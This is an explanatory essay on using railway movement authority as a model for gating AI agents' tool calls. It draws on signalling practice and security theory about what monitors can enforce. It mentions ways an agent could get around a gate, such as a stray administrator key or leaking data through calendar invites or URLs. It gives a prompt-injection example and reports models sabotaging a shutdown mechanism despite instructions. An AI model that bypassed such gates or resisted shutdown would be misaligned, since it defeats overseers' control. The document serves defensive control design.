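# Centrally issued movement authority as a control architecture for autonomous AI agents

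## What a movement authority is and what it would mean for an AI agent

A movement authority is permission for a train to travel to a stated point and no further. A signaller or signalling computer outside the train issues it, and a train without one stays where it is. Engineers have begun to propose a similar arrangement for AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task by operating other software. An agent could delete a file or make a payment only after a separate system had checked the circumstances and permitted that particular action. The main alternative is to give the agent access rights at the start of a task and rely on its judgment about when to use them.

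### The railway case

Suppose a passenger train is standing at a station, with a freight train somewhere on the line ahead. The driver can see half a kilometre of empty track but may not set off on that basis. Equipment along the line reports which stretches are occupied. Once the next few stretches are empty and the points (the movable rails at a junction) lie the right way, the signalling centre sends the train permission to run three kilometres, to a marker well short of the freight train. If the train reaches the marker without further permission, it stops there and waits.

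The European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) glossary entry *Movement authority* describes permission to run to a specific location "within the constraints of the infrastructure". A companion entry, *Revocation of movement authority*, covers cancelling a permission already given. Digirail's Finnish glossary, *Digiradan sanasto* (2026), adds that the signalling system supervises the train's speed.

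Movement authorities are older than radio. On early British lines, police officers controlled the trains, and an officer would hand the driver a painted truncheon as permission to go as far as the next checkpoint, according to Transport Times' *From ‘Painted Truncheons’ to ‘Moving Blocks’*. With the telegraph, the officer at the far end could report that the stretch was clear, so the next permission depended on that report instead of the time since the last train had left. Burns (2016), in *Movement Authorities*, finds such permissions in every railway system for keeping trains apart, and likens issuing one to making a contract between the train and the interlocking, the equipment that prevents conflicting routes. Burns also distinguishes issuing an authority from setting the route, because lining up the points for a train does not yet allow it to go. Similarly, giving an AI agent access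 to a tool need not allow any particular use of it.

### Tool calls, and where a gate can stand

An AI agent differs from a chatbot in having tools. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, defines an agent as an AI system that can plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement, and lists its means of acting as code, command shells, file systems, browsers and outside services. The agent works in a loop of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. It runs inside a controlling program that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the harness.

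A tool call is one request by an agent to act outside itself. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts both reading a private file and deleting it as tool calls. The model produces structured text that names a tool and what to do with it. A model asked to send an email, Perez writes, "emits a request and nothing more". Another program, which holds the passwords, reads the text and carries out the request.

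The natural place for a gate is therefore between the request and the program that would execute it. Every tool call must pass through the gate, which blocks any call that lacks a valid permission. (Security writers call this a policy enforcement point.) In this one respect, software is easier to govern than a train, whose driver can still work the controls whatever the signal shows. But the gate only works if the agent can't get around it, and an agent that can write and run code may find a way. Brooker (2026), writing about Amazon's AgentCore service, describes the remedy as a box with a single hole. The agent runs in an isolated environment, and its only way out is a gateway that applies the operator's policy. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe a remaining gap. If a company's own program calls an outside service directly, for example to enter grades in a university's course system,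 that is not a tool call, so the permission rules for the agent's tools don't apply to it.

One reason to want a gate is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material an agent reads and the agent follows them. For example, an email could contain an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a failure of authorization, because the agent carries out the planted instruction with the authority of the user whose inbox it is. A gate doesn't stop the agent from being misled, but it limits what the agent can do afterwards.

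### The four properties

Plenty of software already asks for permission. What sets the railway pattern apart is that it combines four properties.

1. *Nothing moves without a grant.* A grant is a single permission with stated limits on action, target, conditions and time. A driver with a licence and thirty years' service still needs one for each stretch of line.
2. *The issuer is not the mover.* The issuer is the system or person that decides whether to give a grant, and it is separate from the train or agent that will use it.
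3. *The issuer checks the state of the world for itself.* It does not take the mover's word that the way is clear.
4. *The grant is bounded, and the default is to stop.* Perez found a stark version in the Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898. A driver whose wheels set off a detonator, a small warning charge on the rail, had to stop, and if no signal followed, the driver had to treat the silence as a danger signal.

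The opposite arrangement is on-board judgment, in which the agent itself decides whether an action is safe and allowed. The agent has read the request, the files and the earlier results, so it may notice something the rule-writers didn't think of, and it can act without waiting for permission. But if the agent is mistaken or misled, nothing else checks its decisions.

Firmer instructions may not help. Perez reports an experiment in which Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish ran thirteen models through more than 100,000 trials. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, in up to 97% of runs, even under explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, the standing text that is supposed to outrank the user's messages, made resistance more likely. The models dated from 2025 and the situations were artificial, so Perez takes the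 result to show only that such behaviour is possible.

An agent under outside authority can still use its judgment. A movement authority permits a train to go but does not order it to, so a driver who sees a cow on the line still brakes. An AI agent with a grant of authority would likewise be free to hold back, but it could not go ahead without one.

### Forty storage volumes

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete unused storage volumes in its cloud account. A storage volume is a disk rented from a cloud provider and normally attached to a server. When people shut the server down, they often leave the disk behind, still costing money. Most of these disks hold nothing worth keeping, but occasionally one holds the only copy of something. *Tools Give Models Hands*, by petermccannstrain, describes a real deletion in which a reasonable instruction led to a loss because one file was missing.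 The agent finds forty candidates and asks for permission to delete them. It would receive a grant such as "delete volumes 1 to 40, only if unattached and backed up, until 14:05".

Until that grant arrives, the agent can list the volumes and read their labels but cannot delete any, because it does not hold the digital key needed to delete them. After the grant arrives, it still cannot delete volume 41, even if that volume is plainly junk and the employee who set the task could delete it by hand. The agent does not inherit the employee's rights. These limits fail if the agent can read an old administrator key left in a configuration file.

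The issuer here is a separate program, or perhaps a person for a large batch, and the agent cannot edit the issuer's rules. Oracle A-Team's *The Problem with Trusting the Model* states that "an agent never approves its own action". A second copy of the same model, reading the first one's summary, would meet the wording of this rule but not its purpose, because a planted sentence that fooled the first copy could well fool the second.

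The agent's request may come with a table showing that all forty volumes are unattached and backed up. The issuer ignores the table and checks with the cloud provider which volumes are attached to a server, and with the backup system whether each has a completed copy. This is the hardest part of the pattern to carry over from railways, because "backed up" is a less clear-cut condition than "no train on this stretch". An issuer can check only conditions that someone has written down and that some system can report. The backup system may list a copy that nobody can restore, and nothing in the provider's database shows that the legal department wants volume 17 kept.

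The grant lapses at 14:05. If the agent has worked through twenty-eight volumes by then, it needs a new grant to delete the other twelve. If the backup system does not respond, the issuer refuses the request. A volume's status can also change while a grant is valid. If the issuer checks at 14:00 and an engineer attaches volume 23 to a server at 14:02, the agent will destroy a disk in use unless the gate checks again at the moment of deletion. The "only if" condition in the grant has to hold at each deletion as well as when the grant is issued.

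Stopping partway does no harm in this job, but it would in others. An agent that halts while moving a database might leave neither copy usable, and Perez points out that a halted agent leaves behind tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent. A designer who borrows the railway's default has to work out what a safe stop is for each job.

### Who has proposed something like it

The railway comparison appears mainly in essays. The most direct is an undated one, *The Execution Gap in Safety-Critical Systems*, which addresses the problem seen with volume 23, that the world changes between approval and action. The essay describes an agent acting on a permission from some hours ago as "dispatch without interlocking". It argues that approval needs a further check at the moment of action, but doesn't recommend railway signalling for software. *Kill Switches and Circuit Breakers*, a blog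 post by the vendor Zof AI, contrasts a railway signal, which shows red when it loses power, with software, which tends to let a request through when the policy check times out.

Perez compares trains and AI agents at length, but focuses on stopping them once they are moving rather than on permitting them to start. Perez still argues that, because no one can assure a stop from inside the agent, regulation has to shift to gates and permissions that limit what the system can do before anyone needs to stop it.

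Engineers have been designing much the same thing under other names, mostly in 2026. *Faramesh* (2026) calls it "execution-time authorization" and faults agents that propose an action and carry it out in a single step. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) takes the term "admission control" from Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, where it intercepts each request and rejects any that fails its checks. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes single-use permits. The system rechecks a permit and uses it up at the moment the action takes effect, which is the protection volume 23 needs.

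In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, by Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), each grant starts as issued and ends permanently as consumed, expired or revoked. In each of 100 trials, they made 32 simultaneous attempts to use a single grant, and exactly one succeeded. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) gives an example of default refusal, in which an agent tries to email a summary to a customer's counterparty. If the operator's catalogue has no entry for that type of action, the system refuses it and records the attempt so that the operator can decide whether to add one.

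These designs differ in how much they check the state of the world. Fernandez's checks cover the agent's identity, its token, the policy and its history of requests, all of which an issuer can verify without inspecting the system the agent will act on, such as a disk. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also includes the current state of an account and market conditions. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) focuses on checking the state of the world in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, arguing that a tool's name and settings cannot show whether a medical licence is valid or whether software passed its tests.

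Salfeld-Nebgen's own design comes closest to all four properties. The agent declares what it wants to do and gets a random identifier for that one request. It then goes to several separate services, each of which checks one fact and signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time. A central hub verifies the signatures and applies a fixed rule. If the rule is satisfied, the hub performs the action or issues a narrow permission for it. The hub refuses if any answer is missing, stale or signed for a different request. In one example, an agent that wants to deploy new software needs passing tests, at least two reviewer approvals and no serious known vulnerabilities. Unlike a train, the agent carries the evidence to the hub itself, but it cannot forge the signatures. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that a signature proves which service answered, but not that the answer was true. He also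 concedes that an agent could still reach a harmful goal through steps that are each legitimate.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes moving the decision closer to the agent. The agent can act only through a "legal interlock", which decides whether to allow, deny or escalate each action. The interlock defers to a central system only when the decision depends on facts it cannot hold locally. That should save time, but it makes the authority only partly central.

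Most of this work consists of a specification and a small prototype, and the tests show that the code follows its own rules. Zhu and Wang's system accepted all 20 harmless sequences in their test set and refused all 40 unsafe ones. The tests don't measure whether a company that installed such a system would lose fewer disks, or how much useful work it would give up.

### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence answers this question. Computer-security theory can establish what a gate can enforce, but only if every action passes through the gate, which depends on the installation. Experimenters can put agents behind a gate and count the harmful actions it lets through and the useful ones it blocks, but only in staged tasks. Logs from products in use record what people approve, but seldom what would have happened if nobody had asked them. Railways and other transport systems have far longer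 records, but for vehicles whose safety depends on a few measurable facts such as position and speed. Investigators' reports on accidents and on agents that exceeded their authority give the closest account of how a control fails, but they leave out the times it worked.

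## How railways grant, check and enforce a movement authority

*Railway Signalling Principles* (Pachl, 2021) starts from the fact that a steel wheel on a steel rail has, on average, about an eighth of the grip of a tyre on a road. Trains therefore have braking distances far longer than a driver can see. A driver who waits to see the train ahead may already be too close to stop, so the decision to proceed has to come from outside the train.

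### Clearing a signal

On most lines the authority still takes the form of a lineside signal. Each signal guards a block section, a stretch of track that normally holds one train at a time. Pachl lists the conditions for a signal to clear, or change from stop to proceed. The train ahead must have left the section and must have a stop signal behind it. On railways that use overlaps, that train must also have left the overlap, a further length of track beyond the next signal, kept clear in case a driver brakes badly and runs slightly past the signal. Where trains use the track in both directions, no train may be coming the other way.

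The condition about the stop signal is needed because the detector can be wrong. The section unlocks only when two separate signs, the detector reading and the signal at the far end, indicate that the train has gone. If dirt on the rails makes the detector lose a train halfway through the section, the section reads as clear, but it stays locked because the train has not yet passed the next signal and turned it to stop.

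At a junction, more conditions must be met before a signal can clear. The interlocking must have set and locked every set of points on the route, locked out every conflicting route and confirmed that the track is clear. It must also protect the train's flank against anything coming in from a side track. A stop signal is enough if a driver controls the other movement, but it can't stop a runaway wagon. For that, railways need points that would steer the wagon away or a device that would derail it.

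Pachl works through a small junction with five sets of points and twelve possible routes, some of which conflict with all eleven others. Engineers can list every such conflict before the first train runs, because the layout is fixed. Nobody could list every conflict in advance for an AI agent with a command shell, so an issuer would have to confine agents to a list of known actions or judge new ones as they came up.

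### Finding out whether the track is empty

One common detector is the track circuit. Electric current enters the rails at one end of a section and holds up a relay at the other end. When a train enters, its axles connect the two rails, so the current flows through them instead of the relay. The relay drops, which marks the section as occupied. The relay also drops if a wire breaks or the power fails. The circuit can't distinguish these faults from a train, so its designers made it report the section as occupied in either case. Such a fault makes trains wait unnecessarily but doesn't put them in danger.

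The official *Glossary of Terms and Abbreviations* for the European Train Control System (ETCS), published by ERA, UNISIG and the EEIG ERTMS Users Group in 2023, defines fail-safe design as one in which any expected failure leaves the equipment in a safe state. The definition covers only expected failures. Heavy rust or dirt can insulate the wheels from the rails, so that the current keeps flowing under a train and the section reads as clear. (In the 2009 collision at Fort Totten in Washington, the track circuits had failed to detect a stopped train.) To keep the rails clean, most railways require a minimum of traffic, typically one train a day, according to Pachl. If a day passes without one, the next train has to enter slowly enough for its driver to stop short of anything in the way.

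Unlike track circuits, axle counters work on rusty rails. A sensor at each end of the section counts axles in and out, and the section is clear when the numbers match. Track circuits become unreliable beyond about two kilometres, but axle counters have no such limit. However, somebody has to reset an axle counter after a miscount.

Pachl describes how resetting an axle counter can go wrong. An operator sees an occupied section, can't tell which train last went through, assumes a fault and resets the counter to zero. But a forgotten train is still standing there. A second train enters cautiously and the counter adds, say, 24 axles. Then the forgotten train, which also has 24 axles, leaves and the counter subtracts them. The section now shows as clear with the second train inside it. Operators may therefore reset a section only after they have traced the last train.

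### One permission from request to release

Europe's Rail, the EU's partnership for railway research, is drafting a common design for the next generation of trackside systems. Its *Traffic CS Technical Design Decisions* (2026) is useful here because it separates tasks that older signalling combines. The draft is still under review, and one reviewer approved it only on condition that a safety demonstration follows.

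A trackside planning system turns the timetable into requests for movement authority, and a separate trackside protection system decides whether to grant them. For example, when a train is due to leave a platform, the planning system finds the points the train will need and orders them into position, which it can do only if no other train has claimed them. It then sends the protection system a request that includes the path, speed and operating mode.

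The protection system checks the request against its safety rules, using its own view of the track. It builds this view from trackside detectors and the positions that trains report by radio. If the request breaks a rule, the system rejects it, returns the reason and leaves any earlier permission unchanged. Otherwise it grants the permission, locks the track and sends the train its movement authority. As the rear of the train moves forward, the system releases the track and points behind it. If another permission also covers any of those elements, that permission's claim on them remains in force.

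The planning system can produce errors or be badly programmed without endangering anyone, because it can only request movements. An AI agent would have the same role in this design.

Each permission has several parts:

- The *reserved path* is all the track that the system has claimed for the train.
- The *permission extent* is the part that the train may run over now. It finishes at the end of authority, the point where the train must stop.
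- The *risk buffer* is a stretch beyond that point, in case the brakes perform worse than expected.

A train might have five kilometres of track reserved and permission to use three of them. Two trains' reserved paths may overlap if both trains are going the same way, but the stretches they have permission to use may never overlap.

Europe's Rail also separates permission from authorisation. The permission reserves the track, and the authorisation is the message that lets the train use it. If the message can't be sent automatically, the permission remains and no other train can have that track. If a failed message also cancelled the reservation, a train that had received the message but whose acknowledgement was lost could set off while the system was giving the same track to another train. Because the two are separate, a lost message at worst leaves the track idle.

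The reservation also deals with the check-to-use gap, the interval between check and action in which the engineer attached volume 23. Under railway rules, the engineer could not have attached the volume, because the agent's grant would already have reserved it. To copy this, an issuer must be able to lock resources as well as inspect them, and other people will sometimes have to wait for an agent to finish.

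The draft treats track as occupied when information about it is missing. If a train loses contact for longer than a set time, the protection system replaces its record of the train with an unidentified object, initially the same length as the train. The object may then grow until it reaches track that a detector has proved clear or a train whose position is known.

### Holding the train to its limit

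Automatic train protection can stop a train whose driver misses a lineside signal, because it applies the brakes when the train exceeds its limits. In the radio-based form of ETCS, each train reports its position to a radio block centre, a central computer that sends back movement authorities. Equipment on the train enforces them.

The enforcement depends on stopping distance. If *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes take hold and *a* the rate of braking, the distance is

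*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

A train travelling at 160 km/h (44.4 metres per second) needs about 1,630 metres to stop, assuming a 5-second delay before the brakes take effect and a deceleration of 0.7 m/s² (round figures for illustration). It covers 222 metres during the delay and about 1,411 metres while braking. At half the speed it needs only about 465 metres, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A downhill slope of 1 in 100 reduces the deceleration by roughly 0.1 m/s², which increases the stopping distance at 160 km/h to about 1,870 metres.

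A train travelling at 160 km/h must have authority for more than 1.6 kilometres ahead or already be slowing down. When all goes well, the radio block centre extends the authority before the train gets that close to its end, so the driver doesn't have to brake. A few seconds' delay in issuing the extension does not slow the train if the process starts early enough. An agent that could predict its next few actions could likewise request authority for them in advance.

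The European Railway Agency's (ERA's older name) *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) explains how the on-board computer does this calculation. The computer works backwards from the place where the train must stop to derive a curve of falling speed, using the train's guaranteed emergency braking and the slope of the line. Several times a second, it calculates how far the train would travel if the emergency brake came on now. It assumes the worst case for speed measurement errors and for any acceleration that continues before the brakes reach full force. Once the train reaches the last point from which it could still stop in time, the computer commands the emergency brake, overriding the driver.

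Before that, the driver gets several chances to slow down. An indication comes first, early enough for comfortable braking, and then the permitted speed on the display starts to fall. If the train goes too fast, an audible warning sounds. Some trains then apply the ordinary service brake automatically, since repeated emergency stops damage train and track. The European Railway Agency's *ERA Braking curves tool handbook* (2024) calculates the same limits under the current specification.

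All this assumes that the train brakes as well as the on-board computer predicts. The safety target for the on-board equipment allows one failure per billion hours, but it covers only failures to command the brakes. The European Railway Agency warns that people often confuse this figure with the reliability of the braking itself. Engineers can use ordinary statistics to model how braking varies on dry rails, but wet rails remain very hard to model, so for those they rely on a correction factor from field tests. A train can still run past its limit when grip is poor, as happened before the 2024 collision at Talerddig in Wales.

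A timer determines when a train reacts to a loss of radio contact. The European Railway Agency's *T_NVCONTACT* entry defines it as the longest time a train may go without a safe message from the radio block centre. According to the agency's *Degraded situations (DEG)*, a chapter of the ETCS driver's handbook, the national setting can make the train trip (an enforced emergency stop), apply the service brake or do nothing. If the service brake has stopped the train and no new authority has arrived, the equipment cuts the old authority back to the train's position, and the driver can't go on until the signaller allows it.

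A railway can permit a train to "do nothing" when messages stop for a time, because the train still holds an authority with a fixed end and the on-board computer will still stop it there. ETCS can also put a timer on a section of the authority, so that the train loses that section when the time runs out. This is close to what software engineers call a lease.

### Why taking authority back is harder

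If a message extending an authority is lost, the train stops sooner than it needed to, but if a message shortening one is lost, the train may run on to track that was wanted for something else. A shortening message can come too late even if it arrives instantly. On the figures above, a train travelling at 160 km/h, 1,000 metres from its new limit, will overrun it by more than 600 metres.

Older interlocking practice already allows for the time a train needs to stop. Pachl notes that an operator can always safely cancel a route while no train is approaching its signal. If a train is approaching, the operator first puts the signal back to stop and then has to keep the route locked until the train has stopped. The points have to stay where they are in case the train can't stop before it reaches them. Some railways enforce the wait with a time lock.

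The Europe's Rail draft has two ways to impose a new restriction, such as closing a track. A *request* succeeds only if no existing permission conflicts with it. Otherwise, the signaller can wait for the train to clear the area or seek a shorter permission with the train's cooperation. A *demand*, used in emergencies, applies immediately to new requests for permission to enter, while the protection system resolves conflicts with trains that already have permission. The restriction is only "partially activated" until all conflicts are resolved.

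Issuers for AI agents would need a similar intermediate state. When an operator revokes a grant, the agent may already be partway through a deletion or a payment, so a control panel that showed only "revoked" would be misleading. The draft also requires restrictions to survive a crash of the protection system. Such a loss occurred in 2017, when a signalling computer on the Cambrian line in Wales restarted without its temporary speed restrictions.

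Europe's Rail's interim draft *Reducing Movement Permission by signaller action for an area* (2026) applies the same thinking to a sudden danger. The signaller draws an emergency area on a screen. Trains far enough away get a new authority that stops them at the area's border. Trains that are too close get a stopping point they can reach inside the area.

The system does not trip these trains. The drafters argue that tripping them would add little safety, wear the brakes and make restarting take longer, and could damage heavy freight trains. A driver who keeps control can also avoid stopping somewhere unsuitable. Trains that the system isn't supervising won't receive the new limits, so the signaller has to find them and call each driver. A safety reviewer objected that drawing an area by hand is slow and error-prone in an emergency, and asked for areas prepared in advance. The reviewer also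 wondered who would check that every train had stopped if radio trouble blocked the confirmations.

### What the margins cost

Fixed blocks waste some track. A train that has just entered a two-kilometre section blocks all of it, including the part behind the train. Under moving block, the protected zone follows the rear of the train, and the next train can approach to within its own braking distance plus a margin.

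Pachl points out that moving block saves only the time a train spends running through the block section, which at 160 km/h is 45 seconds for a two-kilometre block and 11 seconds for a 500-metre one. The time for braking distance, for clearing the train's own length and for setting the route remains. On metros, station stops usually limit how closely trains can follow each other. Where fast and slow trains share a line, Pachl considers the improvement over short fixed blocks almost negligible.

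No railway spaces trains on the assumption that the train in front will also need some distance to stop. Doing so would in principle let trains run closer still, as cars do on a motorway, but if the leading train hit something and stopped dead, the one behind would run into it. Trains also need to be far enough apart for points to move between them.

With moving block, the control centre also depends on each train to report where its rear is and confirm that no wagon has come loose. Most freight trains can't yet confirm that they are complete, which is a large part of why railways still use trackside detectors. The 2023 glossary by ERA, UNISIG and EEIG ERTMS Users Group nevertheless allows the radio-based level of ETCS to use a train's own reports to determine which track is occupied.

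Railways are relaxing the rule that an issuer should not rely on a train's own reports, but only for a few measurements from safety-certified equipment that the driver doesn't control. This is very different from accepting an AI agent's own account of whether its action is safe, but it suggests that trustworthy instruments could be placed on the agent's side of the authority check.

Cautious assumptions about braking can also make ETCS intervene needlessly. *ETCS Braking curves*, from the Czech signalling supplier AŽD, describes how ETCS can intervene even when a train is already braking gently and will stop well short of its limit, for example by 30 metres. AŽD's engineers traced this to two assumptions that make the braking curves more restrictive than necessary.

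### Proceeding on sight

When detection or signalling fails, the railway hands part of the decision back to the driver and cuts the speed. In the on-sight mode of ETCS, the train still holds a movement authority, but another train may be standing on the track it covers, so the driver has to watch for one. In staff responsible mode, the driver takes full responsibility for the movement, and the equipment imposes a speed limit. On the earlier assumptions, a train at 40 km/h can stop in about 145 metres. A driver can often see far enough ahead to stop within that distance, which was not the case at 160 km/h.

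Pachl stresses that a signaller must find out why a signal won't clear before overriding anything. The equipment may have failed, but the interlocking may also be holding the signal at stop for a good reason, such as another train on a conflicting route. If the fault is in the detection of a block section, the signaller has to identify the last train through and confirm that it reached a station beyond, that it arrived complete and that a stop signal protects it. If any of this can't be confirmed, the next train must go through on sight. If the fault won't reset, the signaller must repeat the check before every train until a technician arrives.

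That is slow, so many railways mark some automatic signals as permissive. A driver who finds one at red must stop and check the marker, but can then go on at caution without asking anyone. The new risk is that the next signal could fail to turn red behind the cautious train. A second train following at caution would then find that signal showing proceed, with the first train just beyond it. Railways that can't rule this out require a driver who has passed a permissive signal at red to ignore a proceed at the next signal and stay at caution for another section.

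An emergency call has a similar effect across an area. Under the European Railway Agency handbook, every driver who receives one must immediately slow to a speed suitable for running on sight and stay at that speed until the signaller lifts the restriction. Drivers whom the signaller has ordered to stop may not restart on their own judgment, even if the line looks clear.

A fallback like this exists because trains are safer at low speed. An agent can take some actions more cautiously, such as by deleting one volume instead of forty or moving a file to a recycling area before erasing it. But many actions, such as sending an email, have no equivalent of going slowly.

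### Reading the safety record

Railways have used outside permission for well over a century, which shows that the arrangement can work at scale. Simply comparing accident rates before and after ETCS would not show how many lives automatic enforcement has saved. Pachl explains that automatic protection was already standard on European main lines, in many different national systems, so a country that installs ETCS is usually replacing one protective system with another. Other changes over the same decades could also have affected accident rates, as computers replaced relays in new interlockings and digital radio replaced older radio systems.

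The contrast is sharper in North America, where most lines had no automatic protection. After several severe accidents, Congress passed a law in 2008 that required Positive Train Control on main lines with passenger trains, heavy traffic or regular shipments of hazardous materials. The system must prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excess speed, incursions into work zones and movements through wrongly set points. Its effect could be measured by comparing the number of these accidents before and after it was introduced, but Pachl does not give those figures.

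Even a large fall in those accidents would be weak evidence about the effect of central permission itself, because American trains already needed a signal or a dispatcher's authority to proceed before Positive Train Control. On signalled lines, the system added only a computer that enforces the limits. The equivalent experiment with AI agents would give two groups the same permission rules but enforce them automatically for only one group.

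## What an outside gate can enforce in theory, and what it must be able to see

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some would have no clearance, and many would write and run their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported how a panel of specialists would defend such a machine against a malicious user who was authorized to log in. An AI agent poses much the same problem. It is a legitimate user, it can often run code it has written, and text planted by someone else may be steering it.

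### The reference monitor

The panel's proposal depends on a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt a program makes to use data, a device or another program. It checks each attempt against a table that has a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and entries such as "read" or "write". An outside authority decides what the table permits.

Anderson set three requirements:

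1. Nobody can tamper with the monitor.
2. Every attempt goes through it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The Honeywell 635, a commercial computer of the time, failed all three. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read a file or print a page, the program had to call the operating system, which mostly ran with that check switched off. Even if the operating system itself counted as the monitor, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had broken into it several times.

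An issuer built around a second language model would fail the third requirement too, because nobody can test a model's response to every text it might receive. Attempted break-ins can't replace complete analysis because, as Anderson points out, when a team of hired attackers finds no way in, the owner still doesn't know whether the system is secure.

The panel was more hopeful about systems that let users do less. Anderson thought a database on existing hardware could be made reasonably secure if its users could only submit queries, not write programs. By the same reasoning, an agent with six fixed tools is much easier to govern than one with a command shell.

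Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder named the second requirement *complete mediation*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They applied it to start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. They were also wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

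Saltzer and Schroeder also explain why refusal should be the default. A mistake in a list of permitted actions usually leads to a refused request, which someone soon complains about, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets an action through and may go unnoticed for years.

For agents, complete mediation depends largely on who holds the passwords and keys. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a design in which the agent proposes an action, a gateway signs its decision, and a separate component, the only one with credentials to change anything, acts. The paper proves that nobody can pass off an unauthorised action as a valid one without breaking the cryptography, unless the installation has failed. The result has a separate term for each kind of installation failure, such as an action that never enters the record. If the agent finds an old administrator key and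 uses it to delete things, those deletions fall under the term for unrecorded actions, and the proof doesn't cover them.

The gate's position also affects how much information it can use. Surapani and colleagues compare six positions. A gate beside the model has access to the task and the tool call, but the agent may reach the tool another way. A check inside the receiving service is much harder to bypass, but the service may be able to identify only whose credential it received. An isolated environment can block a command that wipes a disk, but it cannot determine whether the user's task called for a particular email. They therefore recommend several layers.

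### Rules that a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Even a perfect monitor can enforce only some rules. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which rules cannot be enforced by a mechanism that observes a program's steps and halts the program before a forbidden one. Such a mechanism has no information about what the program will do later or would have done with different inputs.

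Schneider proves that it can enforce at most *safety properties*, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. They meet three conditions:

- An observer can judge each run of the program by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that follows can repair it.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

In symbols, let Γ be the set of runs that obey the rule, σ a run, and σ[..*i*] its first *i* steps. Γ is a safety property if

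σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is an *i* such that σ[..*i*]τ ∉ Γ for every continuation τ

Every forbidden run, then, has a step after which no continuation could make the run acceptable. The monitor has to stop the program before that step. Ordinary access control fits this pattern because the program has to attempt a forbidden operation at a particular moment.

A monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties. One example is a rule that no user may wait more than ten seconds for a file. The monitor can detect a violation once the ten seconds are up, but it can't prevent one, because halting the program doesn't stop the clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) accounts for this by separating actions that a mechanism can prevent from actions that it can only observe. In the earlier example of the forty storage volumes, a gate can prevent the agent from deleting volume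 23, but unless the volume is locked, the gate can only observe the engineer attaching it to a server.

### A gate with two states

Schneider gives the example of a program that may not send messages after it has read a file. A similar rule for an agent would be "no external message after reading confidential data". The gate that enforces it is a small state machine that starts in a state called *clear* and moves to *exposed* when the agent first reads confidential data.

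| State | Agent's next step | Gate's response | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Read confidential data | Allow | Exposed |
| Clear | Anything else | Allow | Clear |
| Exposed | Send an external message | Refuse | Exposed |
| Exposed | Anything else | Allow | Exposed |

Suppose an agent reads a public price list, emails it to a customer, opens the payroll file, writes a summary for the finance director and then tries to email the customer again. The gate allows the first four steps and refuses the fifth, even if the email only says "See you on Tuesday". To do this, it needs only one bit of memory, recording whether the agent has opened the payroll file. A gate without memory could not tell the two customer emails apart in this way, because the agent has permission both to read payroll and to send email.

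Schneider's monitor shuts the program down, whereas this gate blocks one step and lets the agent continue. Adding the option to block a single step does not enlarge the set of enforceable rules.

Defining the steps is harder. Schneider warns that the machine enforces the intended rule only if "send" covers every way of sending, including obscure ones. An agent could put a salary into a calendar invitation, a public code repository or the address of a web page it fetches. Reading is also hard to define, since payroll figures might reach the agent through a search result or another agent's summary. If the designers miss one of these routes, the data will still get out even though the gate works as specified.

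### Finishing the job

A gate that can only block actions cannot make an agent finish a task. Schneider describes a shop whose software, once a customer has paid, may do nothing except provide the service. A monitor can enforce that rule, but the shop can still stop and keep the money. "Payment is always followed by service" is not a safety property, because however long the customer has waited, the service could still arrive. A gate can prevent an agent from deleting the old copy of a database before the new one is complete, but it can't make the agent complete the new one. Railway signalling also keeps trains apart without ensuring that any of them arrives.

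A monitor that can also alter the sequence of actions can enforce more. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, by Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, studies monitors that suppress an action, let the program continue as if it had happened, and carry it out later. For example, an agent might move money between two accounts in the same database. The gate holds back the withdrawal until the agent requests the matching deposit, and then releases both. If the agent never requests the deposit, neither account changes.

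This rule is not a safety property, because a withdrawal alone breaks it but the next step can repair the violation. Ligatti and colleagues prove that such monitors can enforce a wider class, called *renewal properties*. An infinite run obeys a renewal property exactly when it keeps returning to points where everything so far is acceptable. Every safety property qualifies, and so do rules about complete transactions. A rule that the agent must eventually close every file it opens does not qualify if there are two or more files. The agent could always open another file before closing the one already open, so each file would eventually be closed but they would never all be closed at once.

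The method works only for actions that the monitor can simulate. Ligatti and colleagues give email as a counterexample. A monitor can't simulate sending a message, wait for the reply, see what the program does with it and then decide whether to send the message. Holding actions back therefore works much better for changes inside one database than for interactions with the outside world.

### Information flow

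Suppose a company asks an agent to tell a supplier whether it accepts a quotation. The agent has read the company's confidential budget, and it replies "no". Whether the reply reveals anything about the budget depends on whether the agent would have answered differently if the budget were larger, which a record of this one run can't show. The rule "reveal nothing about the budget" concerns a whole set of possible runs, so it fails Schneider's first condition.

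In practice, a gate has to enforce a stricter rule that makes the leak impossible. The strictest such rule would allow nothing. The two-state machine allows more and still prevents the leak if it covers every channel, but it also refuses "See you on Tuesday".

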